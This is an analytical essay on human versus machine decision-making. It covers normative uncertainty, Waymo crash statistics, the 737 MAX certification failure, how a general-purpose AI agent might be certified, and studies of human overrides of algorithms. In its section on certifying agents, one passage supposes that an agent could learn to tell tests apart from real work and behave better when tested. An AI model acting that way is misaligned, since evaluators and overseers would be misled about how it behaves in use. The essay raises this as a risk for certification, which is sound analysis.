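Some people think that anyone affected by an important decision is entitled to have a human make it. European data protection law has adopted a version of this idea. In *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) asks what could justify such a right. According to the law professor Cary Coglianese in *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review), Huq finds every justification inadequate and suggests that people should instead demand better decisions, whether from humans or machines. Cox calls this the Better Decision Argument.

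The argument starts from the fact that people already make many choices when they design a machine, so those who ask for a human decision want human judgement specifically after the machine has assessed somebody. If they object that the machine is biased, its defenders reply that people are biased too, and that engineers should correct the machine. If they object that it treats people as numbers, its defenders reply that a busy official can do the same. On this view, each objection amounts to a demand that decisions have some good quality, such as fairness, and whether a machine can provide it is a technical question.

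Cox mentions Catherine Taylor, who was denied federal housing assistance in the United States because an automated background check wrongly flagged her file. The mistake was corrected only after a conscientious person took the trouble to look. The case seems to show the short-term benefits of human review, but Huq warns against confusing these with the best long-term policy, which may be to improve the machine. An infallible machine would not have flagged Taylor's file.

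Huq makes an exception for decisions that involve ethical judgement. Cox doubts that the exception can last, because it rested partly on what machines couldn't do in 2020. Machines can now write plausible legal opinions, and some judges have begun to consult them.

### Judges who don't know what they ought to do

Cox thinks the Better Decision Argument fails for a different reason, which is that people are often unsure what they ought to do even when they know all the facts. She calls this "normative uncertainty". It differs from disagreement, because a judge sitting alone can be uncertain. It also differs from the problem of giving a machine the right instructions. Cox describes a children's programme in which children tell a robot to make sure they never have to clean their playroom again, and the robot puts the children in the trash. The children knew what they wanted but expressed it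 badly, whereas an uncertain judge doesn't know what she should want the machine to do.

This uncertainty also weakens a popular argument for human judges, that only they can give the real reasons for their decisions. Cox imagines a woman who hacks a runaway driverless car and steers it into a cyclist to save a crowd. The cyclist sues her. The judge finds two legal theories equally plausible, but they give opposite answers, and each implies that ruling the other way would be a serious mistake. Cox thinks the judge could rationally flip a coin but couldn't admit this in his written opinion, because both theories imply that a coin toss is the wrong basis for the ruling. He would have to give reasons other than his real ones. Few cases are this evenly balanced, but Cox argues that judges have similar reasons to conceal their uncertainty in more ordinary hard cases.

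Cox's objection to the Better Decision Argument is that nobody can promise a better decision without knowing what would make it better. Designers might simply build the most plausible theory into the machine. Cox argues that this is irrational because it ignores what is at stake if the theory is wrong. Suppose the designers are 90% confident in a theory on which ruling for the plaintiff would be a minor mistake, and give a 10% chance to another on which ruling for the defendant would be a terrible one. A machine built on the first theory would rule for the defendant. But if the terrible mistake were 100 times as bad as the minor one, ruling for the defendant would be about 11 times as bad in expectation as ruling for the plaintiff. Cox warns that such calculations are often impossible, because rival theories may not share a common scale for measuring mistakes, but a sensible judge would still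 take the second theory into account.

The objection applies to machines with one fixed theory. Cox accepts that engineers could build machines that are uncertain about what people want and that ask before acting. She also thinks chatbots could help judges find flaws in their own moral reasoning, though she worries that the chatbots might flatter judges or erode their skills.

Cox wants to replace the question of whether humans or machines decide better with the question of how much to decide at once, which she calls the "scope of choice". A family, for example, can plan a week's dinners at once or choose each one separately. For driverless cars, she favours deciding a great deal in advance, because there is no time to deliberate in an emergency. Human drivers also follow simple rules, such as not swerving for squirrels. Courts may exist partly to confront hard cases, which is a reason for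 them to decide more narrowly, perhaps one case at a time. Cox offers no general method for choosing the scope, and she doesn't conclude that people have a right to a human decision.

A sentencing machine isn't infallible merely because it applies one theory without mistakes, though an uncertain human judge wouldn't necessarily reach better decisions.

### When a correct decision isn't enough

The Better Decision Argument may also leave out empathy. Coglianese, who is sympathetic to automated government, concedes that it might be less empathic even if it were smarter and more accountable. If empathy is part of what makes some decisions good, and machines can't have it, a right to a better decision could sometimes require a human.

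Susienka argues that even when a machine reaches the same conclusion as human experts, a person sentenced to life in prison deserves to have someone understand what this means for him and take responsibility for it. She calls this "bearing the moral weight" of the decision. Without it, she thinks, the court denies him recognition respect, the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect we owe people simply because they are people. A judge who only reads out a machine's sentence hasn't taken responsibility for it, and the machine can't take responsibility either.

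Susienka focuses on relationships that carry special duties, such as those between doctors and patients, and on decisions that leave time for thought. She treats driverless cars as a separate problem, so her argument does not support keeping a steering wheel for passengers.

She also says that we can learn nothing about an individual case from probabilities, which goes too far. A patient has good reason to care that an operation succeeds nine times in ten, even though the figure comes from other patients. Her point about recognition is stronger because it doesn't depend on the machine making mistakes.

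But recognition may not require an override. A doctor could study an infallible machine's recommendation, accept it as her own judgement, explain it to the patient and answer for it. Citing a Council of Europe report by the legal scholar Karen Yeung, Susienka objects that people in this position may become "moral crumple zones", taking the blame for systems they only partly control. This is a serious danger for an official who approves 200 decisions a day. A hospital could reduce the danger for doctors by giving them enough time to understand each recommendation and talk to the patient.

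Susienka's other argument supports the override more strongly. When judges and jurors apply a law, they can also ask whether anyone should obey it. She mentions people who defied the Fugitive Slave Act, an American law that required the return of people who had escaped from slavery. A machine that applied this law without error would have returned every one of those who had escaped, and people would still have had an excellent reason to overrule it.

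Susienka allows that a society might sometimes accept the loss of human decisions in exchange for other benefits. She also wouldn't stop someone from choosing an AI judge, which might appeal to a person treated unfairly by human judges. She still thinks people have a moral right to a human decision in some cases, and wants public debate to settle which.

### Who pays for human agency

The best reply to these concerns is that acting on them may lead to other people's deaths. Suppose a hospital owns a machine that never misses a tumour, but lets its radiologists overrule it because making decisions is good for their moral character. One of them overrules it and misses a woman's cancer, and she dies. Her family might forgive an unavoidable mistake, but they would have every reason to be angry that the hospital chose to protect the radiologist's moral agency when it could have prevented this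 one.

The woman's death also ended her own agency, so anyone who values moral agency must count hers as well as the radiologist's. The free-will answer to the problem of evil faces the same objection, since a murderer's free act ends the freedom of the murdered child. People can also exercise moral agency in bringing up their children, keeping promises and helping their neighbours, where a mistake is much less likely to kill a stranger.

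This reply is convincing for missed tumours and avoidable collisions. If a machine were infallible at preventing them, the value of exercising moral agency wouldn't justify letting people overrule it when someone else would be harmed.

The argument for deferring to a machine that never errs has less force when people disagree about what counts as an error. If two patients need the same ventilator, the one who goes without may die, whether a person or a machine decides. That patient is harmed by a choice between saving more lives and saving more years of life, and can reasonably ask who made that choice and why.

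People might also agree to accept the risks of human decisions. Citizens could decide, after open debate, to keep human judges even though a machine would convict fewer innocent people. This might be fair if everyone were equally likely to be wrongly convicted. But if most of the people wrongly convicted came from one poor neighbourhood, a vote by the rest of the country wouldn't make the decision fair to them.

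## What a safety certificate proves

The argument for deferring to a certified machine holds only if the machine is safer than humans when an authority certifies it and remains so afterwards. A certificate is only as reliable as the tests and crash records it is based on.

### Counting rare deaths

Although many people die on the roads, deaths are rare per mile driven. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation study by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that their death rate was no higher.

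Suppose the cars kill nobody during the test. If p is the chance of a death in any one mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−pn) when p is tiny. Researchers usually want 95% confidence, which here means that cars as deadly as human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of finishing the test without killing anyone. So e^(−pn) must fall to 0.05, which happens when pn is about 3. Dividing 3 by the human rate of 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile gives 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

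A single death during the test would raise the distance to about 435 million miles. Showing that the cars are slightly safer than people also takes many more miles than showing that they are no worse. Kalra and Paddock calculated that cars with a death rate 20% lower than that of human drivers would need to drive 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving any improvement, and 11 billion for an 80% chance.

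Injuries are easier to study because they are more common. Fewer than 4 million miles without an injury would show that the cars injure people no more often than human drivers do.

When Kalra and Paddock wrote, Google's fleet of 55 cars had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode. The project later became Waymo, which reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by June 2026, almost exactly the distance in the first calculation. But that calculation assumed no deaths and a single unchanging system.

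### What the Waymo data show

Waymo compares its cars with the average human driver on the same kinds of road in the same cities, giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashes regardless of who was at fault. Over the 271.3 million miles, its cars had about three crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, where human drivers would have had about 58. That difference is too large to be due to chance. If the estimate of 58 is right, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is 85% to 99%.

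The best outside check is *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), which covers 2021 to 2024. It comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Driverless-car companies must report even minor scrapes to the government, while human drivers often report nothing, so the researchers kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police.

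| | Waymo | IIHS |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 271.3 million | about 50 million |
| Crashes with serious injury or death | 95% fewer | not given |
| Crashes with any injury | 82% fewer | 81% fewer |
| Crashes that set off an airbag | 82% fewer | not given |
| Crashes people would report to police | not given | 68% fewer |

In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars had 76% fewer reportable crashes in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and 4% more in Austin, where there were few crashes to count. The study relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. Other companies don't publish their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate how often their cars crash, and Waymo's record is no evidence that those cars are safe.

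Outside researchers dispute how much these comparisons show. *We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) quotes Phil Koopman, an emeritus professor of engineering at Carnegie Mellon, who points out that Waymo's cars drive around half of their California miles empty, with no passenger who could be injured in a crash.

Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, estimated how much empty cars affect the injury figures. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes in the sample, compared with 66% of the human ones. When a driverless car had a passenger, the figure was 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference. This estimate concerns how severe crashes are, not how often they happen. Waymo replies that its airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes fell by as much as injuries did. So although empty cars probably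 make the injury figures look better, they can't account for most of the reduction.

Jang also found that in the more serious rear-end crashes, driverless cars hit other vehicles about an eighth as often as other vehicles hit them. For human drivers the two numbers are equal. This may help explain why rear-end crashes fell less than most other kinds in Waymo's own data. Rear-end crashes with injuries fell by 48%.

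Another objection is that the cars get help from remote staff. A Waymo car can request information from them when it encounters a confusing scene. Missy Cummings, who proposed certifying weapons instead of requiring human control over them, says a company can't claim that its car is safe without disclosing how much of this "human babysitting" it needs. She has a point, because the safety record belongs to the cars and the staff together. If a company halved its remote staff, its certificate would no longer describe the system on the road, even if the cars hadn't changed.

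The sharpest disagreement is about deaths. By January 2026, Waymo's cars had been in two fatal crashes over about 127 million miles. Neither was clearly caused by the Waymo. In one, a speeding driver hit a line of stopped cars that included a Waymo. In the other, a car hit a motorcyclist after he ran into the back of a Waymo. Zipper reports a calculation of miles per death in which Waymo is deadlier than the average American driver, who covers about 80 million miles for each death.

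The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* (its author discloses that her wife works at Google) replies that this comparison counts deaths in two different ways. Most fatal crashes involve several vehicles. The figure of 80 million counts each death once across all of them, whereas the Waymo figure assigns the whole death to one car. Counted the same way as Waymo's cars, human drivers are in a fatal crash about once every 56 million miles, slightly more often than Waymo.

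The correction is right, but two crashes are too few to show whether Waymo's rate is higher or lower than that of human drivers, who would have been in about 2.3 over the same distance. At the usual 95% confidence level, two crashes are compatible with any true rate from about a tenth of the human one to about three times it. Another man died in Dallas in August 2026, when a car knocked him into a Waymo in the opposite lane (CBS News, *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo*, 2026). Waymo accepts that it hasn't driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths. Koopman thinks about 2 billion miles would be enough.

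The Argument maintains that cars that so rarely cause serious injuries will very probably also cause fewer deaths. This is a sensible bet, and governments often act on weaker evidence. A certificate could fairly state that Waymo's cars injure fewer people than the average driver on these cities' streets, but it could state only what the authority expects about deaths.

### Safer than whom?

A driverless car can be safer than the "average driver" in these comparisons without being safer than most drivers. The average driver is more dangerous than the typical one because, as Sparrow and Howard point out, a small share of young or reckless drivers causes most road deaths.

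Suppose 100 people each drive a million miles. Ninety are careful and have one crash each, while the other ten are reckless and have 21 each. Together they have 300 crashes, an average of three per driver. A machine that has two crashes per million miles crashes a third less often than the average driver but twice as often as a careful one.

| | Crashes when people drive | Crashes when the machine drives |
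|---|---|---|
| 90 careful drivers | 90 | 180 |
| 10 reckless drivers | 210 | 20 |
| All 100 | 300 | 200 |

Sparrow and Howard say the right conclusion depends on our ethical theory. A consequentialist, who judges policies by their overall results, would introduce the machine as soon as it was safer than the average driver, since that would prevent 100 crashes. A follower of Kant might object that this sacrifices the safety of 90 people to benefit others, and might wait until the machine was safer than most drivers, or even the best one. Sparrow and Howard side with the consequentialist on public-health questions. They also expect the disagreement to matter only briefly, because engineers who can build a machine safer than the average driver should soon be able to build one safer than the best.

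But their consequentialist has a better option in this example. If only the ten reckless drivers switched to the machine, crashes would fall to 110. Those ten are hard to find in advance, but courts and insurers already identify some of them. Careful drivers would benefit too, because they would meet fewer reckless ones.

The example also weakens the reductio, which assumes that each override replaces a safer decision-maker with a less safe one. For 90 of these 100 people, taking the wheel would put the safer driver in control. A defender of the reductio can reply that reckless drivers may be the most likely to take the wheel and are unlikely to think of themselves as reckless.

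How much this matters depends on how far the machine beats the average. If it cut crashes by 95%, Waymo's figure for serious injuries, it would have 0.15 crashes per million miles in the example, far fewer than the careful driver's one. If it cut them by 68%, the reduction IIHS found for reportable crashes, it would have 0.96, barely fewer than the careful driver. Real drivers don't divide so neatly, but the example shows why a careful driver needs to know how much safer than average the machine is, which a certificate that said only "safer than average" would leave out.

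Britain's benchmark, the careful and competent driver, avoids this problem in principle, but it is hard to apply to crash records because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive. Waymo has compared its software with a simulated driver who is never impaired and always watching the hazard, but it has no real crash rate for such drivers. It can make a narrower comparison with people who drive newer cars. In the study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo had 90% fewer injury claims than drivers of newer cars and 92% fewer than drivers in general, so the age of people's cars explains very little of its advantage.

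### What testing can miss

A good safety record in one set of conditions may be weak evidence of safety in another. When a power cut turned off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many of Waymo's cars stopped and blocked major intersections. The company's cars have also driven into flood water.

Waymo's safety comparison leaves out freeways. In November 2026, California barred the company's cars from its freeways. According to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*, the state said that three of the cars had driven into closed construction zones on separate occasions and another had tried to get past a police car that was slowing traffic. It called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said that nobody had reported a collision or injury from driving in closed lanes. The state's warning doesn't contradict the figure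 of 95% fewer serious crashes on city streets, because the warning concerns freeways.

Companies also change their software after testing it. Waymo combines the results of all its software versions because, it says, separating them would leave too few miles to analyse each one. Koopman objects that a bad update could suddenly make the cars dangerous, and wants companies to "reset the odometer" after every major update. But Waymo said in 2026 that its cars were driving just over 4 million miles a week. At that pace, a new version would need more than a year to reach 275 million miles, and engineers would probably have replaced it by then. A regulator who accepted only crash statistics would therefore probably never be able to approve the version in use.

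Updates meant to fix a fault can also fail. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that in November 2026 the regulator began investigating whether the repair had worked, because most of the reported incidents happened after the day Waymo said it had installed the new software on every car.

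A fault in shared software differs from a human error because every car has it. As Sparrow and Howard put it, vehicles running the same software effectively have the same driver. When Waymo issued two recalls in November 2026, over closed freeway lanes and police hand signals, they covered all 4,488 of its vehicles, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*. (The Machine Record mentions a report of 3,871.)

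This also weakens the statistics. The usual margins of error assume that one crash doesn't make another more likely. That is roughly true of human drivers, since one driver falling asleep doesn't cause others to do the same. But if a rare error in a digital map made every car in a fleet ignore red lights, the fleet could drive hundreds of millions of miles with an excellent record before the error occurred, and then have dozens of crashes in an hour. Shared software also has an advantage over human drivers, because a successful repair reaches every car at once.

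Finally, the statistics leave out some harms. To match police records, Waymo excludes crashes in which nothing touched its car. If a cyclist swerved around a stopped Waymo and hit a van, the comparison wouldn't include the crash. Police records omit the same kind of crash for human drivers, so the comparison is fair if people stop in awkward places as often as Waymo's cars do. Nobody has established that they do. The school-bus incidents didn't appear in crash statistics either, because the cars hadn't hit anyone.

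Koopman also thinks governments should count deaths per person instead of deaths per mile, since convenient driverless cars may lead people to travel more. Waymo answers that total driving would have to rise by more than 80% to cancel out its benefits, but the actual threshold is much higher. If its cars have 80% fewer injury crashes per mile, they would have to drive more than five times as far as the cars they replace to cause more of those crashes. The worry is more serious for people who would otherwise have taken a bus or train, which are safer than cars.

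### The Boeing 737 MAX

The worst recent case of a safety certificate failing is the Boeing 737 MAX. Boeing based the plane on an airliner from the 1960s but gave it larger engines, mounted further forward, which tended to push the nose up in some manoeuvres. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved part of the tail to push the nose down. Boeing wanted the plane to handle like older 737s so that airlines wouldn't have to retrain their pilots in simulators. It left MCAS out of the pilots' manual with the agreement of the American regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certified the plane in March 2017.

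The plane had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. On 29 October 2018, the sensor it was using on Lion Air Flight 610 from Jakarta read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS pushed the nose down and the pilots brought it back up more than 20 times before the plane crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

Boeing and the FAA then told pilots how to cut power to the tail motor and let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on a repair. That December, the FAA estimated that without a repair the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime.

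On 10 March 2019, a sensor failed on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 shortly after it left Addis Ababa. The crew cut the power to the motor, but at that speed the force of the air made it too hard to move the tail back by hand. They turned the power on again, and MCAS pushed the nose down once more. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

Regulators around the world grounded the plane within days. The FAA let it fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed MCAS so that it compared both sensors and no longer pushed the nose down repeatedly.

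Several groups investigated how the plane had passed certification. Boeing had assumed that pilots would quickly recognise and correct an unwanted movement of the tail, and had tested this in a simulator. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests didn't include the sensor failure itself, which sets off several other alarms at the same time. Indonesia's investigators criticised the reliance on a single sensor and the lack of information for pilots.

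Late in development, Boeing had also increased how far MCAS could move the tail in a single activation, from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. An international panel of regulators found that the certification documents hadn't been updated to reflect such changes, and that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's tests were adequate.

A committee of the US House of Representatives blamed both Boeing and the FAA, which had delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. Both maintained that the plane had complied with the rules. The committee thought the rules were badly flawed if a plane could comply with them and still crash twice in five months.

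The MCAS case shows that approval by an independent authority adds little if the authority depends on the manufacturer to tell it what needs testing. It also shows how a fault can survive when people test each part of a system separately. The sensor, the software and the pilots' reactions each looked acceptable under Boeing's assumptions, but the crashes happened when a failure in one put all three under strain. The case doesn't refute the claim that any particular machine is safer than humans, because nobody had certified MCAS as a better pilot than a human.

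### Could anyone certify a general-purpose AI agent?

Cars and planes are relatively easy to certify because they do a limited job. A general-purpose AI agent, a program that carries out many steps of a task by itself, might write software and then negotiate with a supplier, so it has no obvious operating domain. There is also no standard unit, like the mile for cars, for measuring how much it has done, and it is unclear which humans it should be compared with.

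Suppose an agent completes 3,000 test tasks without doing any serious harm. By the same reasoning as for road deaths, this shows with 95% confidence that it does serious harm in fewer than one task in 1,000. If customers then gave it a million tasks a day, it could still do serious harm almost 1,000 times a day. Even this weak guarantee holds only if the test tasks resemble the ones customers will set.

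The regulator's 2026 finding about school buses suggests how hard it is to make tests resemble real use. A stopped bus with flashing red lights is a specific, familiar hazard that engineers can simulate thousands of times, yet Waymo released a repair that may not have worked. No engineer could simulate every situation that might arise once an AI agent has access to a company's email and bank account.

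An agent might also behave differently because it is being tested. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution only while a test was running. The company's engineers did this deliberately, but an agent that had learned to tell tests from ordinary work could end up behaving better in tests without anyone intending it.

Fisher and colleagues observed in 2020 that most existing standards barely covered autonomy and uncertainty, if at all. They also argue that certifiers sometimes need to know why a system acted as it did. For example, speeding is a fault if the car misread the limit, but the car may be working well if it speeds briefly to avoid a crash. Knowing the reason would matter even more for an agent that can pursue a goal in many ways, because its past actions are a poor guide to what it will do in a new situation.

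An authority could still certify an agent for a narrow job. It might test one version at sorting referral letters in a hospital, compare its errors with those of the clerks who now do the job, and forbid the hospital to connect it to anything else. The argument for deference could then apply when the agent sorts letters, but not when somebody asks it to choose patients' treatment.

### What would make a certificate strong enough

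The argument for deferring to a machine works only if its certificate supports the claim that it makes safer choices than this person, in these conditions, today. A single approval based on past averages can't support such a specific claim.

The margin over human drivers matters most. A machine that crashes 10% less often than the average driver may crash more often than most of the people it replaces, and a small error in counting crashes or miles could account for the whole difference. A machine that crashes 80 or 90% less often, compared with careful drivers where possible, would still be safer however most of the disputes described above were resolved.

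The evidence must also come from a source other than the manufacturer. IIHS concluded that the federal reporting system isn't good enough to monitor driverless cars as their numbers grow. Requiring every company to report its driverless miles would cost little and would let outsiders calculate crash rates. The authority also needs engineers who understand the machine well enough to design tests that its maker didn't think of, including tests in which several things go wrong at once.

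A certificate should name the software version and the conditions it covers, and it should lapse if either changes too much. An authority could require the manufacturer to run each new version through simulations of every known failure, then release it to a small part of the fleet first to limit the damage from a shared fault. Requiring the manufacturer to restart its mileage count after every update would be too strict. Kalra and Paddock recommended a similar approach in 2016, with pilot studies, scheduled safety reviews, and rules that regulators revise as they learn more.

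A certificate like this would give a passenger on an ordinary city street good reason to believe that the car drives more safely than she does. She would have much less reason to believe it if the road ahead were flooded and the car kept going, because she could see a danger that the certificate might not cover. Testing the car alone cannot show whether she could take over in time, or whether people who take over usually make things better.

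## Whether human overrides help or harm

A passenger who reaches for the wheel of a certified car may accept that it drives better than she does on average, but at that moment she cares whether it is about to make a mistake she could prevent.

### The broken leg

The psychologist Paul Meehl described this problem in 1954, in a book comparing clinicians' judgement with statistical formulas. Suppose a formula uses facts such as a professor's age and academic subject to predict a 90% chance that he will go to the cinema tonight. You then learn that he has just broken his leg. The formula doesn't include broken legs, because they are too rare to show up in the data used to build it. You would be right to predict that he will stay at home, even if the formula's predictions have been more accurate than yours for years.

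A formula can be better than people on average without being better in every case. Overriding it is reasonable when you have information the formula lacks and nobody could doubt what that information implies. For example, a passenger might hear a police officer shout that the bridge ahead has collapsed, while the car has no way to interpret the warning.

But most reasons for overruling a formula are less conclusive than a broken leg. Someone might overrule it because the professor looked tired at lunch, or once said that he disliked the film's director. In 1989, Meehl, Robyn Dawes and David Faust argued that clinicians who are free to depart from a formula find too many exceptions, and so overturn more correct predictions than wrong ones.

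### Counting errors repaired and errors added

Suppose a machine handles 100,000 cases and errs in 100 of them. A human supervisor spots 40 of these errors and repairs 32. (Spotting a fault isn't always enough, as the second 737 MAX crash showed.)

The supervisor also sometimes steps in when nothing is wrong. If she intervenes in 0.1% of the 99,900 correct cases, or about 100 times, and spoils a fifth of those cases, she adds about 20 errors. The total is then 100 − 32 + 20 = 88, so her supervision has prevented 12 errors. But if she intervenes in just 0.5% of the correct cases, she adds about 100 errors and the total rises to 168.

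To state the condition generally, let e be the machine's error rate. The supervisor spots a share d of its errors and repairs a share r of those she spots. She intervenes in a share f of the correct cases and spoils a share s of those. Her overrides reduce the number of errors only if

e × d × r > (1 − e) × f × s

The left side is the benefit of overrides, and the right side is their harm. As the machine's error rate approaches zero, so does the benefit, because there are fewer errors to correct, but the harm approaches f × s. The table shows the total errors in 100,000 cases for machines of different quality.

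| Machine alone | With a supervisor who intervenes in 0.1% of correct cases | With one who intervenes in 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 700 | 779 |
| 100 | 88 | 168 |
| 10 | 27 | 107 |
| 0 | 20 | 100 |

The first supervisor does more harm than good once the machine makes fewer than about 62 errors in 100,000 cases, and the second does so once it makes fewer than about 310.

This calculation assumes that the supervisor behaves the same way however good the machine is. She might intervene less often as the machine improves, which would reduce the harm from her overrides. But she would probably also watch less closely and miss more of the remaining errors.

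The condition also treats all errors as equally bad. If a person's overrides repaired 32 errors that would each have killed someone, and added 100 that each only made a passenger late, the overrides could still be worthwhile. Multiplying each side of the condition by the average harm of the errors on that side corrects for this. This favours letting passengers request a stop over letting them steer, since an unnecessary stop in a safe place does little harm but an unnecessary swerve at speed can kill.

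### Experiments that compare people, AI and both together

These figures are invented, but researchers have run many experiments on how well people work with AI. Most of them compare people who have AI help with people who don't. Testing whether overrides help requires comparing a person using the machine with the machine alone.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Hedges' g is roughly the number of standard deviations between two groups' average scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one.

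The result depended on which of the two was better. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both of them (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). For example, one group of researchers used the same experimental design for several tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
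| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust themselves. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output. Telling people how confident the AI was, or explaining its answer to them, made no significant difference.

These experiments are probably the best evidence against overrides, because people worsened the results of machines that were better than they were, the kind a certificate is supposed to identify. The AI got more than a quarter of the hotel reviews wrong, so people had plenty of errors to correct, but they still did more harm than good. With a machine that rarely errs, they would have fewer chances to help.

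The pattern has persisted with newer AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse experiments with generative AI, and collected 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People again did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the combination again did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the effect sizes came from comparisons that included the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether adding a human improved on the AI's own performance.

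These are averages over very different tasks, and many of the participants were crowdworkers or students. A crowdworker paid a small sum to judge hotel reviews has less skill and less at stake than a surgeon. The studies also mostly measure average performance, which is a poor guide to whether people catch rare, potentially fatal errors.

Trials with doctors give mixed results. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Access to the model therefore barely helped the doctors, presumably because they often ignored it or asked it the wrong questions.

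*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* reports a randomised trial in which doctors with AI help did about as well as the AI alone. Their odds of success were 1.24 times the AI's, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.45 to 3.44. The trial was too small to show whether the doctors improved or worsened the AI's results, and either effect could have been large.

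Doctors clearly outperformed the AI in *AI-Based EMG Reporting*, a randomised trial of reports on electrical tests of nerves and muscles. The AI alone scored 0.70 on average, while doctors scored 0.94 with or without it. A hospital that had stopped doctors from correcting this AI would have harmed its patients. But no honest authority would have certified the AI as better than the doctors, so the trial doesn't count against deferring to machines that really are better.

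### Judges, managers and social workers

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges in a large American city who decided whether to release defendants before trial. An algorithm estimated the risk that each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. In 37,855 cases, the judges overrode 12% of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain.

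A judge who releases fewer people will have fewer of them reoffend, so the researchers compared each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. They estimated what detained defendants would have done if released by looking at judges who released nearly everyone below a given risk score. Because the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, those judges' results showed roughly how risky all defendants below that score were.

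On average, the judges' overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70% would have done better by overriding at random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The better judges seem to have been more skilled at recognising when the algorithm had missed something important. In a survey, they gave more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and financial resources, which the algorithm didn't consider. The other judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race. They also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which did little to predict misconduct. After hearing a case in which a defendant on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, they became more likely to detain other defendants whose own risk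 was low.

Giving only the best judges the power to override would be difficult, because Angelova and colleagues could estimate how many such judges there were but could not reliably identify them. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, also cautions that 62 is a small sample. The city could instead give the algorithm the information that good judges use, where it is possible and fair to record it, so that judges have one less reason to overrule it.

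Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018), in *Discretion in Hiring*, studied 15 firms that introduced job tests for low-skilled service workers. Among managers with similar applicants, the more often a manager appeared to hire against the tests' recommendations, the worse their hires were on average.

The best evidence in favour of human discretion comes from child protection. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) reports a randomised trial, with a sample of 4,681, in which teams of social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For families in the treatment group, the team could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years, but was free to ignore it. Children in this group had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries than those in the control group, although the teams investigated about the same share of families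 in both.

Grimon and Mills think the workers got this result because the score saved them from having to piece together a family's history, so they could concentrate on what the algorithm didn't know, such as the details of the new allegation. The workers didn't get it just by investigating the children with the highest scores. Grimon and Mills estimate that the workers and the algorithm together probably did better than the algorithm would have done alone, but they couldn't test this directly because leaving the decisions to the algorithm was legally and practically impossible.

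One reason for the difference between the judges and the social workers may be what each algorithm predicted. The judges had a single legal aim, to minimise misconduct, and their algorithm predicted misconduct. The social workers had to decide where a visit would do the most good, but their algorithm predicted which children were most likely to enter foster care. Even if it did that very well, people could still have been needed to decide where to visit. A certificate that a machine is better than people at one task is therefore weak evidence against letting them overrule it on a slightly different task.

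### Automation bias

People can also fail to override a machine when they should. One cause is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it or despite contrary evidence. In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) call the bias weak when people don't check the output and strong when they follow it despite contrary evidence.

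In the weak form, someone follows the machine without checking easily available evidence. In one experiment, 120 final-year medical students prescribed drugs using simulated software. When the software gave wrong advice on simple cases, they made 65.8% more errors of commission (acting on a wrong prompt) and 33.3% more errors of omission (failing to act because no prompt appeared) than students without software advice, partly because they looked up less of the information that could have exposed the mistakes.

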